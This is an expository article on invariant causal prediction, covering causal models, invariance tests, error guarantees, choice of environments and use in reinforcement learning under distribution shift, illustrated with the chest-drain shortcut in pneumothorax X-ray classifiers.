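# Invariant causal prediction and its use in reinforcement learning under distribution shift

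## Environments, causes and why predictors stop working

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical method for finding the direct causes of a target variable by comparing data from several settings. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. ICP relies on the fact that the way a target depends on its direct causes usually stays the same when other parts of the system change, while many other correlations shift or vanish. This also matters for prediction under distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it learned from, and for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

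Chest X-rays are a well-documented example of a predictor that stops working. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax (the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

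Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Li, Dapamede and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of eight large pretrained image models in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025). A chest tube was present in 77% of the cases with the smallest pneumothoraces, compared with 11% of the X-rays without the condition. The two best classifiers reported caught about 96% of these small pneumothoraces when a tube was present, but without a tube, all eight did no better than guessing.

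*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the drain effect in a second collection of X-rays (0.85 with drains, 0.77 without). It also cites an earlier result in which a classifier's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.74 when applied to a different collection. Drains may not explain all of that fall, since the two collections differ in other ways.

If somebody can name the misleading feature, it can be addressed directly. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician warned an AI coding agent about drains. The agent trained a drain detector, used its output to rebalance the training data and penalised the classifier for encoding drains. On drain-free X-rays from a hospital in Nagoya, AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898. This approach relied on a clinician who already knew which feature was misleading. ICP is for cases where nobody knows, but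 the data come from several places.

### Structural causal models and environments

ICP works on named variables such as test results, not on pixels, so it helps to reduce the drain problem to three of them. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. Here is a small one:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

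In each equation, the right side determines the left side, but not the reverse. For example, $X_1$ might be the severity of an injury, $Y$ the size of the pneumothorax, and $X_2$ the amount of drainage the patient gets. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its ancestors are its direct and indirect causes, and its descendants are the variables it affects. So $X_1$ is a parent of $Y$ and an ancestor of $X_2$, and $X_2$ is a descendant of both. The graphs below have no cycles. A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that affects both a predictor and the target, such as an unrecorded smoking habit.

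An environment is a setting in which data are collected. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses hospitals as its leading example, and *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) uses countries and successive blocks of time. The analyst knows which environment each data point came from, and the distribution of the data may differ between environments.

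Now suppose two hospitals share the equation for $Y$, with $\varepsilon_Y$ of variance 1, but differ in the rest, a set-up that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) also uses. In hospital A the variance of $X_1$ is 1 and that of $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.25, because drainage there follows the size of the pneumothorax closely. In hospital B both variances are 4. With unlimited data and all means at zero, least-squares regression gives:

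| Predictors | Best fit in A | Best fit in B | Mean squared error in A | Error of A's fit when used in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $X_2$ | $0.89X_2$ | $0.56X_2$ | 0.22 | 3.22 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | $0.20X_1 + 0.80X_2$ | $0.80X_1 + 0.20X_2$ | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Anyone choosing a model on hospital A's data would include $X_2$, since it cuts the error by four fifths, and more data from A would only confirm the choice. In hospital B, the same model has 2.6 times the error of the one that uses only the cause. This happens because the best weights depend on $s$, the variance of $\varepsilon_2$. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) derives them for this kind of chain as $s/(1+s)$ on $X_1$ and $1/(1+s)$ on $X_2$. When a model includes an effect of the target, even the best weight on the true cause therefore changes with the environment.

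### Interventions

The hospitals differ because something changed the equations or noise of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Any such change is an intervention, whether or not an experimenter made it. A do-intervention fixes a variable at a value. For $X_2$, it replaces the equation with $X_2 = a$, which removes the arrow from $Y$ to $X_2$. A soft intervention changes a variable's noise or equation but still lets the variable vary. Peters and colleagues consider soft interventions that scale the noise to $A\varepsilon$ or shift it to $\varepsilon + C$. Going from hospital A to hospital B scales $\varepsilon_1$ by 2 and $\varepsilon_2$ by 4.

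ICP requires that no intervention acts on $Y$ itself, but the analyst does not need to know which variables changed, or how. This suits hospitals and economies better than a method that needs a list of interventions, because such a list rarely exists.

### How a graph implies independence

A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent given certain others, and d-separation is the rule for reading these independencies off the graph. A path between two variables can make them dependent whichever way its arrows point. Conditioning on a set of variables $S$ (comparing only cases that agree on $S$) closes some paths and opens others.

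- In a chain $A \to B \to C$ or a fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$, the path is open until $S$ contains $B$.
- In a collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$, the path is closed until $S$ contains $B$ or one of its descendants.

Colliders are the surprising case because selecting on a shared effect can make unrelated causes correlated. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and they may be unrelated across all cars. But among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

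If $S$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $S$ in any data the model can produce. Variables can also be independent without being d-separated if effects cancel exactly. In an example from Peters and colleagues, $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$ and $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y$, so $Y$ is independent of $X_2$ even though $X_2$ is its parent. The assumption that rules out such cancellations is called faithfulness.

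In the causal graph, a node $E$ represents the environment, with an arrow to every variable whose equation or noise differs between environments. A set of predictors $S$ is invariant if the target $Y$ has the same conditional distribution given $S$ in every environment, that is, if $Y$ is independent of $E$ given $S$. In the hospital example, $E$ points to $X_1$ and $X_2$. Conditioning on $X_1$ closes the path $E \to X_1 \to Y$, and the path $E \to X_2 \leftarrow Y$ is already closed because $X_2$ is a collider, so $\{X_1\}$ is invariant. Adding $X_2$ to the set opens the second path, and leaving out $X_1$ opens the first. The graph therefore gives the same pattern as the table without any regression.

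### The invariance principle

In general, the target's conditional distribution given all its parents is the same in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on the target. The target can be written as $Y = f(X_{\mathrm{pa}}, \varepsilon_Y)$, where $X_{\mathrm{pa}}$ are the parents and $\varepsilon_Y$ is independent of them. Given $X_{\mathrm{pa}} = x$, the target is distributed as $f(x, \varepsilon_Y)$, which is the same in every environment if $f$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon_Y$ are. Bühlmann rightly calls the proof trivial, and the difficulty is in meeting its conditions.

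The set has to contain all of $Y$'s parents. If it omits one, a shift in the missing parent looks like a change in $Y$. Indirect causes can't safely replace parents, because in $A \to B \to Y$ an intervention on $B$ changes the relation between $A$ and $Y$.

Hidden confounders can break invariance in a subtler way. Suppose $X$ causes $Y$, a hidden variable $H$ affects both, and the environment $E$ changes $X$. Then $X$ is a collider on the path $E \to X \leftarrow H \to Y$. Conditioning on $X$ opens this path, so the set $\{X\}$ is generally not invariant, even though $X$ is a true parent of $Y$.

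The assumption that nobody intervenes on the target also rules out changes to the target's noise. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the same three-variable chain but lets the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ differ between environments. The slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ is still 1 in every environment, so the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ stays the same, but the scatter around that mean changes, and so does the conditional distribution. ICP's assumptions exclude that case, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* points out.

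The principle is much older than ICP. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, called it autonomy, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. He used the example of a car. Tests on a flat, dry road could establish a relation between throttle position and top speed that is accurate enough to drive by. That relation has little autonomy because a change in any working part can break it, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics hold for one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo argued that a structural change in a system of equations may replace one equation and leave the rest intact, while a relation derived by combining several equations can fail when any one of them does. The regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ above is a derived relation.

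Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to the changes one has in mind. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) likewise notes that a model can be invariant to some changes and not to others. A claim that a model is stable must therefore specify the environments it covers. According to the historian of economics Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, economists mostly neglected Haavelmo's work on autonomy until 1976, when Robert Lucas raised the problem again for relations that break down when policy changes.

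Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. He relied on intuition and factual knowledge to find autonomous relations, and called this "an art". Peters and colleagues reasoned from invariance to causes. If the parents always form an invariant set, then any set that fails a test of invariance cannot be the full set of parents, and this can be tested on data. Bühlmann says nobody had considered this direction before, and suggests that it became useful only once large and varied datasets made invariance easy to check. The converse does not strictly hold, because sets other than the parents can also be invariant, particularly when the environments hardly differ. ICP therefore reports only the variables shared by all the sets that the test does not reject.

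### Decisions and rewards

Reinforcement learning adds actions, and its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step $t$, an agent (the program choosing the actions) observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the system moves to state $s_{t+1}$. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards, usually discounted over time as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. The aim is a policy with a high expected return.

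A contextual bandit is the one-step case of reinforcement learning. The agent sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward, and the action does not affect the next context. A doctor choosing a treatment for each new patient faces roughly this problem if patients do not affect one another. ICP applies most directly in this setting, with the reward $R$ as the target and the context and action as candidate causes. Often the learner has only records of past decisions. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in those records, and it may differ between environments.

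### Where a shift enters

For an invariant set $S$, Wu and colleagues split the joint distribution in environment $e$ into three factors:

$$p_e(x, y) = p_e(x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S)\; p_e(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S, y).$$

Only the middle factor lacks the subscript $e$. A shift in the inputs changes the first factor, as when one hospital sees more severe injuries than another. ICP tolerates such shifts and also depends on them, because it works by comparing environments that differ. A shift in the mechanism changes the middle factor, as when a new drug alters how the disease develops. In that case, the guarantee no longer holds.

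The last factor holds the variables outside $S$, including effects of the target such as drains. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) states that if a shift affects how a disease produces a symptom, the symptom cannot be used to detect the disease. This holds for a model carried over unchanged, but a hospital with its own labelled data could refit the model.

With actions in the picture, the policy becomes a separate source of change. For a contextual bandit the distribution of the records is

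$$p_e(x, a, r) = p_e(x)\; \pi_e(a \mid x)\; p_e(r \mid x, a),$$

and any of the three factors may differ between environments. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) gives a medical example of a policy shift: doctors and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe beta blockers to smokers. Drains are another. When pneumothorax is the target, the rule for inserting drains acts downstream of it, and a new rule spoils the drain as a predictor. When recovery is the target, inserting a drain is an action that comes before it, and a new rule changes $\pi_e$ while leaving the effect of drains on recovery as it was.

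If doctors act on something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks, and it also affects recovery, it is a hidden confounder. The recorded relation between action and reward can then change with the behaviour policy even though the biology has not. In an MDP, actions also help determine which states come next, so changing the policy shifts the distribution of inputs at every later step.

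## Running the procedure: test every set of predictors, keep what they share

ICP tests every possible set of predictors and keeps the variables that all invariant sets share. Peters and colleagues developed it mainly for linear models, where testing a set means comparing regressions.

### The assumption and the hypothesis

Suppose there are $p$ candidate predictors, and write $X^e$ and $Y^e$ for the predictors and the target in environment $e$. The linear version of ICP assumes that some vector of coefficients $\gamma^*$ satisfies, in every environment,

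$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F_\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*}.$$

$S^*$ is the set of predictors with nonzero coefficients in $\gamma^*$. The intercept, the coefficients and the noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ (with mean zero and finite variance) stay the same across environments, while the distribution of the predictors can change in any way.

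Peters and colleagues deliberately kept the word "causal" out of this assumption. By the invariance principle, the target's parents satisfy it in a linear SCM without hidden confounders or interventions on the target. Below, $S^*$ stands for the parents, although the guarantee covers any set that satisfies the assumption.

Since $S^*$ is unknown, ICP tests every set $S$ of predictors as a candidate for it. The null hypothesis $H_{0,S}$ states that there are coefficients $\gamma$, all zero outside $S$, and a noise distribution $F$ such that $Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e$ in every environment $e$, with $\varepsilon^e \sim F$ independent of $X^e_S$. Only the least-squares coefficients can satisfy this. So $H_{0,S}$ is true exactly when regressing $Y$ on $X_S$ gives the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in every environment, and the residuals are independent of $X_S$.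 The empty set is also a candidate, and its null hypothesis is that $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment.

### The three steps

1. For each of the $2^p$ sets $S$, test $H_{0,S}$ at level $\alpha$. Accept $S$ if the test does not reject it.
2. Report the intersection of the accepted sets, $\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ accepted}} S$.
3. For each accepted set, compute a $(1-\alpha)$ confidence region for the coefficients from the pooled data, with coefficients outside the set fixed at zero. The union of these regions is the confidence region for $\gamma^*$.

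The level $\alpha$ is the test's maximum chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. The test can accept a set that isn't invariant merely because there is too little data to reject it. With a perfect test, step 2 would return the identifiable causal predictors, the variables that belong to every invariant set.

### Three variables, three environments

The chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ from the hospital example, with new variances, shows what the intersection does. Let $X_1$ have variance $v$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance $w$, all Gaussian with mean zero. The three environments have $(v, w)$ equal to $(1,1)$ in A, $(4,1)$ in B and $(1,4)$ in C. Compared with A, B changes only the variance of the cause $X_1$, and C changes only the noise variance of the effect $X_2$.

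With unlimited data, we can calculate each regression from the variances. With no predictors, the residual variance is the variance of $Y$, $v+1$. Regressing on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 1. Regressing on $X_2$ gives a coefficient of $(v+1)/(v+1+w)$ and a residual variance of $w(v+1)/(v+1+w)$. With both predictors, the coefficients are $w/(1+w)$ for $X_1$ and $1/(1+w)$ for $X_2$, as in the hospital example, and the residual variance is $w/(1+w)$. The table lists the coefficients, with residual variances in brackets.

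| Set | A: $v=1, w=1$ | B: $v=4, w=1$ | C: $v=1, w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | none (2.00) | none (5.00) | none (2.00) |
| $\{X_1\}$ | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| $\{X_2\}$ | 0.67 (0.67) | 0.83 (0.83) | 0.33 (1.33) |
| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | 0.50, 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50, 0.50 (0.50) | 0.80, 0.20 (0.80) |

An analyst with data from A and B accepts $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, because each set's row has matching entries in the two columns. Their intersection is $\{X_1\}$, the correct answer. The larger set is accepted even though $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, because nothing has disturbed the equation for $X_2$. The larger set also fits better, with half the residual variance, but ICP drops $X_2$ because the accepted set $\{X_1\}$ does not contain it.

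With A and C, the procedure accepts $\emptyset$ and $\{X_1\}$, so it outputs their intersection, which is empty. The true set is accepted, but so is the empty set, because $Y$ has the same variance in both environments. The procedure also rejects both sets that contain $X_2$, but the empty output doesn't show this.

With all three environments, $\{X_1\}$ is the only set that passes the test, so ICP returns $\{X_1\}$ and its coefficient of 1. Environments B and C together would be enough to give the same result. Peters and colleagues prove that, under certain general conditions, every parent can be identified from the environments.

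### Testing one set with finite data

Real regressions never agree exactly, so ICP needs a test that can tell a real difference from chance. Peters and colleagues propose two.

Method I holds out one environment at a time. For a set $S$ and an environment $e$, it fits a least-squares regression to the data from all other environments, predicts $Y$ in $e$ and collects the prediction errors in a vector $D$. The test statistic is

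$$T = \frac{1}{n_e\,\hat\sigma^2}\; D^\top V^{-1} D, \qquad V = I + \mathbf{Z}_e\,(\mathbf{Z}_{-e}^\top \mathbf{Z}_{-e})^{-1}\,\mathbf{Z}_e^\top .$$

Here $n_e$ and $n_{-e}$ are the numbers of observations inside and outside $e$, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the error variance estimated outside $e$. The matrices $\mathbf{Z}_e$ and $\mathbf{Z}_{-e}$ hold the values of the predictors in $S$ inside and outside $e$, plus a column of ones for the intercept. In $V$, the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the noise in the new observations, and the other term accounts for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The statistic is roughly the average squared prediction error in $e$ divided by the error variance elsewhere. It should be close to 1 if the coefficients and the noise variance are the same everywhere, and different coefficients or a noisier target in $e$ increase it. If the noise is also Gaussian,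 $T$ follows an F-distribution with $n_e$ and $n_{-e} - |S| - 1$ degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. The economist Gregory Chow published this test in 1960.

Method I uses each environment in turn as $e$ and rejects $S$ if any of the p-values is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments. This Bonferroni correction keeps the total chance of a false rejection at or below $\alpha$. In the example, the regression on $\{X_2\}$ fitted in A has an error variance of 0.67 in A and 1.00 in B.

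Method I inverts a matrix with one row per observation in $e$, so Peters and colleagues suggest using a random subsample of a few hundred observations. The manual for their R package, *Invariant Causal Prediction* (Meinshausen, 2019), gives a default limit of 200.

Method II fits one regression to the pooled data and examines its residuals. For each environment, a t-test compares the mean residual inside that environment with the mean outside it, and an F-test compares the variances. A Bonferroni correction over environments combines the t-tests into one p-value and the F-tests into another. The p-value for the set is twice the smaller of these two, and Method II rejects the set if this value is below $\alpha$. The method is approximate because it treats the estimated coefficients as exact, but it is faster and extends to yes-or-no targets through logistic regression. In simulations, Peters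 and colleagues got very similar results from both methods. The Python package causalicp implements only Method II.

Both methods check less than the full hypothesis, since they compare only coefficients, means and variances. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) gives an example of a violation they miss: $Y = 2X$ plus noise in two environments, where the noise has the same mean and variance in both but a different shape. The guarantee still holds, because a set that satisfies the full hypothesis also satisfies the weaker one, so a valid test of the weaker one rejects the true set with probability at most $\alpha$. However, checking less reduces power, the chance of rejecting a false hypothesis.

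Low power can leave the output empty even in the three-variable example. With equal amounts of data from A and B, Method II applied to $\{X_2\}$ gives a pooled slope of 0.78 and residual variances of 0.70 in A and 0.85 in B. By a normal approximation, Method II needs about 1,200 observations per environment to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in variance at $\alpha = 0.05$. For the empty set, where the variances are 2 and 5, about 55 are enough. An analyst with 200 observations per environment would therefore usually reject the empty set but accept both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$, which share no predictor, so the output would be empty.

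Meinshausen's package has an option for a better test, which also checks whether the residuals are correlated with the predictors within each environment. For $\{X_2\}$ those correlations are −0.23 in A and 0.15 in B, large enough to detect with a few hundred observations.

### Why false causes are rare

The main theorem states that if $S^*$ satisfies the assumption and the test has level $\alpha$, then

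$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof is short. The hypothesis $H_{0,S^*}$ is true, so the test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it does, $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain anything that one of its sets lacks. Hence

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(\text{the test accepts } S^*) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

The argument uses the test's validity only at the true set, as Heinze-Deml and colleagues make explicit. In practice, the test has to be valid for every set, since any of them might be the true one. The argument doesn't require the test to have any power, as Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022) point out in *Invariant Ancestry Search*. A test that never rejected anything would also satisfy the theorem, because ICP would then always return the empty set.

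With ten candidate predictors, ICP runs 1,024 tests, and at a level of 0.05 some of them will probably reject a true hypothesis. ICP doesn't need the usual correction for multiple testing, because only a false rejection of $S^*$ can put a false cause in the output. Wrongly rejecting another invariant set may enlarge the intersection, but the intersection stays inside $S^*$ as long as $S^*$ is accepted. Wrongly accepting a set can only shrink the intersection.

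Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, express the same point through p-values for single variables. Write $p_S$ for the p-value of set $S$, and give variable $i$ the largest p-value among all sets that leave it out:

$$p_i^* = \max_{S \,:\, i \notin S} p_S.$$

ICP then reports exactly the variables with $p_i^* \le \alpha$, provided the test accepts at least one set. Suppose the data from A and B give p-values of 0.001 for $\emptyset$, 0.40 for $\{X_1\}$, 0.02 for $\{X_2\}$ and 0.55 for $\{X_1, X_2\}$. The sets without $X_1$ are $\emptyset$ and $\{X_2\}$, so $p_1^* = 0.02$. The sets without $X_2$ are $\emptyset$ and $\{X_1\}$, so $p_2^* = 0.40$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, ICP reports $\{X_1\}$.

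If $i$ is not a cause, then $S^*$ is one of the sets that leave it out, so $p_i^* \ge p_{S^*}$. This bound is the same for every non-cause, so any of them can enter the output only if $p_{S^*} \le \alpha$. That happens with probability at most $\alpha$, however many non-causes there are.

ICP needs no correction for testing many sets because it takes their intersection. Mogensen and colleagues instead propose taking the union of all minimally invariant sets (invariant sets that have no smaller invariant set inside them). With unlimited data, this union contains everything that ICP finds, and all its members are ancestors of the target. But with finite data, they have to test each set at level $\alpha/2^p$, and their guarantee also requires a test with enough power to reject sets that aren't invariant, because wrongly accepting one can add variables that aren't ancestors.

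ICP needs a correction when it runs on several targets. When Peters and colleagues searched for causes among yeast genes, they divided $\alpha$ by 1,479, the number of genes that experimenters had deleted.

They also checked the theorem on simulated data from 100 kinds of linear Gaussian model, with 1,000 datasets each. At $\alpha = 0.05$, ICP's rate of naming any false cause stayed at or below 0.05, while every other method they tried reached 0.4 or more in some settings. The data satisfied ICP's assumptions by construction, so the simulations confirm the theorem but do not test how ICP performs when those assumptions fail.

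### Intervals for the coefficients

The confidence region for $\gamma^*$ can fail if the test rejects $S^*$, or if it accepts $S^*$ but the region computed for that set misses the true coefficients. Each happens with probability at most $\alpha$, so the region contains $\gamma^*$ with probability at least $1-2\alpha$. Heinze-Deml and colleagues, for example, ran their tests at $\alpha = 0.1$ and claimed 80% coverage for effect sizes. By this bound, $\alpha = 0.025$ guarantees at least 95% coverage.

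For each accepted set, Methods I and II compute ordinary regression intervals from the pooled data. They apply another Bonferroni correction, using the $1-\alpha/(2|S|)$ quantile of the t-distribution, so that the intervals cover all $|S|$ coefficients simultaneously. Pooling is valid because, given $S^*$, the target has the same conditional distribution in every environment.

With unlimited data from A and B, the two accepted sets give the coefficient pairs $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. Reporting each coefficient separately gives an interval from 0.5 to 1 for $X_1$ and from 0 to 0.5 for $X_2$. These intervals are wide because the analyst cannot tell which model is right. More data from the same two environments would not narrow them, but data from a third environment such as C would.

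If any accepted set leaves a variable out, the variable's interval includes zero, because its coefficient in that set is zero. So if the interval excludes zero, every accepted set contains the variable. In small samples, however, a variable may appear in every accepted set and still have a coefficient too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Missed causes

The theorem limits false causes but not missed ones. In simulations by Peters and colleagues, ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings. LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54 but offers no limit on its errors.

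Li and Goeman simulated a harder case, in which eight of ten candidate predictors were true causes. They generated 11 environments with 50 observations each and shifted the mean of a single variable in ten of them. With the weakest shifts and $\alpha = 0.05$, ICP found an average of 1.37 of the eight causes.

More data solves only part of this problem. Suppose the variables form the chain $U \to W \to Y$ and the environments differ only in $U$. Then $\{U\}$, $\{W\}$ and $\{U, W\}$ are all invariant, and their intersection is empty even with unlimited data. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, a 2017 paper that extends the method to data collected over time, notes that interventions that leave fewer sets invariant make the output larger.

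The chain also shows that ICP's output need not be invariant. Here the output is the empty set, but the distribution of $Y$ changes between environments. Anyone who wants a stable predictor should therefore choose one of the accepted sets rather than assume the intersection is one of them.

The level $\alpha$ is also an error rate over all uses of the method, including those that return an empty set. If the environments barely differ, nearly every output is empty, and the few non-empty ones come from chance rejections. The share of non-empty outputs that contain a false cause can then be much higher than $\alpha$.

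### Stopping early

The number of sets doubles with each added predictor. Thirteen predictors give 8,192 sets, and thirty give more than a billion. ICP can often avoid testing them all if it starts with the empty set, then tests single variables, then pairs, and so on. It can stop as soon as the accepted sets have no variable in common, because the output will be empty regardless of the remaining tests. This happens immediately if the test accepts the empty set. If the accepted sets still share a variable, ICP has to keep testing, because accepting another set could remove that variable from the output.

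Stopping early can make the intervals invalid. With A and C, the search would end at the empty set, which fixes both coefficients at zero. It would never reach $\{X_1\}$, where the coefficient is 1, so the reported interval for $X_1$ would miss the true value. Meinshausen's package therefore leaves early stopping off by default. According to its manual, the intervals lose their coverage for values other than zero when the option is on.

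### Reading an empty output

The output can be empty even when some of the candidates are causes of the target. An empty output can arise in three ways, and the list of accepted sets shows which one applies.

If the test accepts the empty set, the target looks much the same in every environment. Either the environments did not change its causes, or they changed them too little for the test to detect. In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020), the graphical version of this condition is called stability. The empty set is not stable if any environment intervenes on an ancestor of the target. The remedy is more data, or environments in which the suspected causes vary more.

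The accepted sets can still help rule variables out. The same paper proves that each ancestor of the target belongs to at least half of all stable sets. With A and C, $X_2$ belongs to neither accepted set, so with unlimited data the analyst could conclude it is not an ancestor of $Y$.

**The test accepted some sets, but they share no predictor.** This often happens when two predictors can substitute for each other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues used a nonlinear version of ICP to look for causes of national fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine candidate predictors. They accepted three sets. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with economic and other variables. The intersection was empty because the two mortality rates are highly correlated and no set needed both.

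But every accepted set contained at least one of the two rates. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call a group of variables a defining set if every accepted set includes at least one of its members and no smaller group within it has this property. If the test accepts the true set of causes, at least one member of the defining set must be a cause. So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, infant mortality or under-five mortality is a cause of fertility, though we can't tell which from the data. When the researchers varied both rates together, all the accepted models predicted that fertility rises with child mortality, whereas some predicted no effect when only one rate was varied.

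Li and Goeman turn this into a count. For any group of variables $R$, they calculate

$$t_\alpha(R) = \min_{S \text{ accepted}} |R \cap S|,$$

the smallest number of members of $R$ that any accepted set contains. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every group $R$ contains at least $t_\alpha(R)$ true causes. The bounds hold for all groups at once, because they all depend on the single event that the test accepts $S^*$. An analyst can therefore look at the data first and choose the group afterwards.

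In the simulation where ICP found 1.37 causes on average, the bound for all ten candidates averaged 3.24. The bound is also useful when ICP's output is not empty. In data on 4,739 US school pupils, ICP at $\alpha = 0.1$ identifies two causes of completing a bachelor's degree: the pupil's test score and having a father without a degree. The bound also implies that at least five variables in a particular group of eight are causes. Li and Goeman recommend reporting these bounds in place of the plain intersection, and there is little reason not to, since they need no further assumptions and recover everything that ICP finds. They don't help if the analysis accepted the empty set, because every bound is then zero.

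**If the test rejects every set**, this suggests that the assumption is wrong, because the test should accept $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if it held. There may be a hidden confounder, an intervention on the target or a nonlinear relation. Peters and colleagues define the output as empty. Li and Goeman define it as the set of all candidates, because no accepted set leaves any of them out. Both conventions satisfy the theorem, but the empty output is safer in practice because the alternative declares every candidate a cause just when the model looks wrong.

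Meinshausen's package reports this case separately. It rejects the whole model if no set has a p-value above a goodness-of-fit cutoff, by default the larger of 0.01 and $\alpha$. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues tested at a much smaller significance level but set the cutoff at 0.1, so they made no claim about a gene unless at least one set fitted reasonably well.

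## Choosing environments and what they can identify

The causal predictors ICP can identify depend on the environments. With only one environment, the empty set always passes the invariance test, so ICP returns the empty set. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable causal predictors, because a set of predictors that is invariant across many environments is also invariant across any subset of them.

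### What can count as an environment

Peters and colleagues allow four kinds of environment: observational data, a known intervention on a known variable, an intervention whose target is unknown, and observational data collected under different conditions, such as another place, period or simulator configuration. An analyst can combine them.

Environments must not intervene on the target, and changing how the target is measured counts as an intervention. If the target is the size of a pneumothorax and two hospitals measure it differently, the comparison between them is invalid.

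The environments should also overlap in their predictor values. Patel (2026) points out in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that invariance is meaningful only for values that occur in every environment. If every injury in one hospital is worse than every injury in the other, the hospitals have no comparable patients, and a linear test has to extrapolate. Large differences between environments make invariance informative but also harder to test.

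### Splitting a single dataset

When all the data come from one setting, the analyst can create environments by splitting on a variable $U$ that the target does not affect, such as one that precedes it in time. Given its parents, the target is independent of all its non-descendants, so for any grouping rule $h$,

$$Y \mid X_{S^*} \;\overset{d}{=}\; Y \mid X_{S^*},\, h(U) = z.$$

The true set therefore stays invariant and the guarantee holds.

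It helps to leave $U$ out of the candidate predictors. Once $U$ is known, the group label adds no information, so the set $\{U\}$ is always invariant and ICP can return at most $U$. But leaving $U$ out is safe only if it has no direct effect on the target, since otherwise the candidates are missing one of the target's parents. Ideally, $U$ is what economists call an instrument, a variable that changes the candidate causes and affects the target only through them.

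Splitting the data on a descendant of the target can make ICP return a false cause. Take the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ with all noise variances equal to 1, and split the data by whether $X_2$ is above or below zero. Among cases with the same $X_1$, a high $X_2$ usually means that noise has raised $Y$. In a regression of $Y$ on $X_1$, the average residual is therefore 0.46 in the high-$X_2$ group and −0.46 in the other, so with enough data ICP rejects the true set, $\{X_1\}$. It also rejects the empty set, but it accepts $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ because the group depends only on $X_2$. The output is $\{X_2\}$, an effect of the target, and this error becomes more likely as the sample grows.

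Splitting on $Y$ itself usually makes every set of predictors fail, because the group label carries information about $Y$ that the predictors don't. Peters and colleagues also rule out splits on hidden variables that affect $Y$. These mistakes are easy to make. For instance, if doctors transfer patients with a large pneumothorax to a specialist centre, the centre is not a valid environment for studying pneumothorax size.

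### Merging environments

Merging valid environments preserves the guarantee, because the target has the same distribution given its parents in each environment and therefore in any mixture of them. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds if some observations have the wrong environment label, provided the labelling errors do not depend on the target or its effects.

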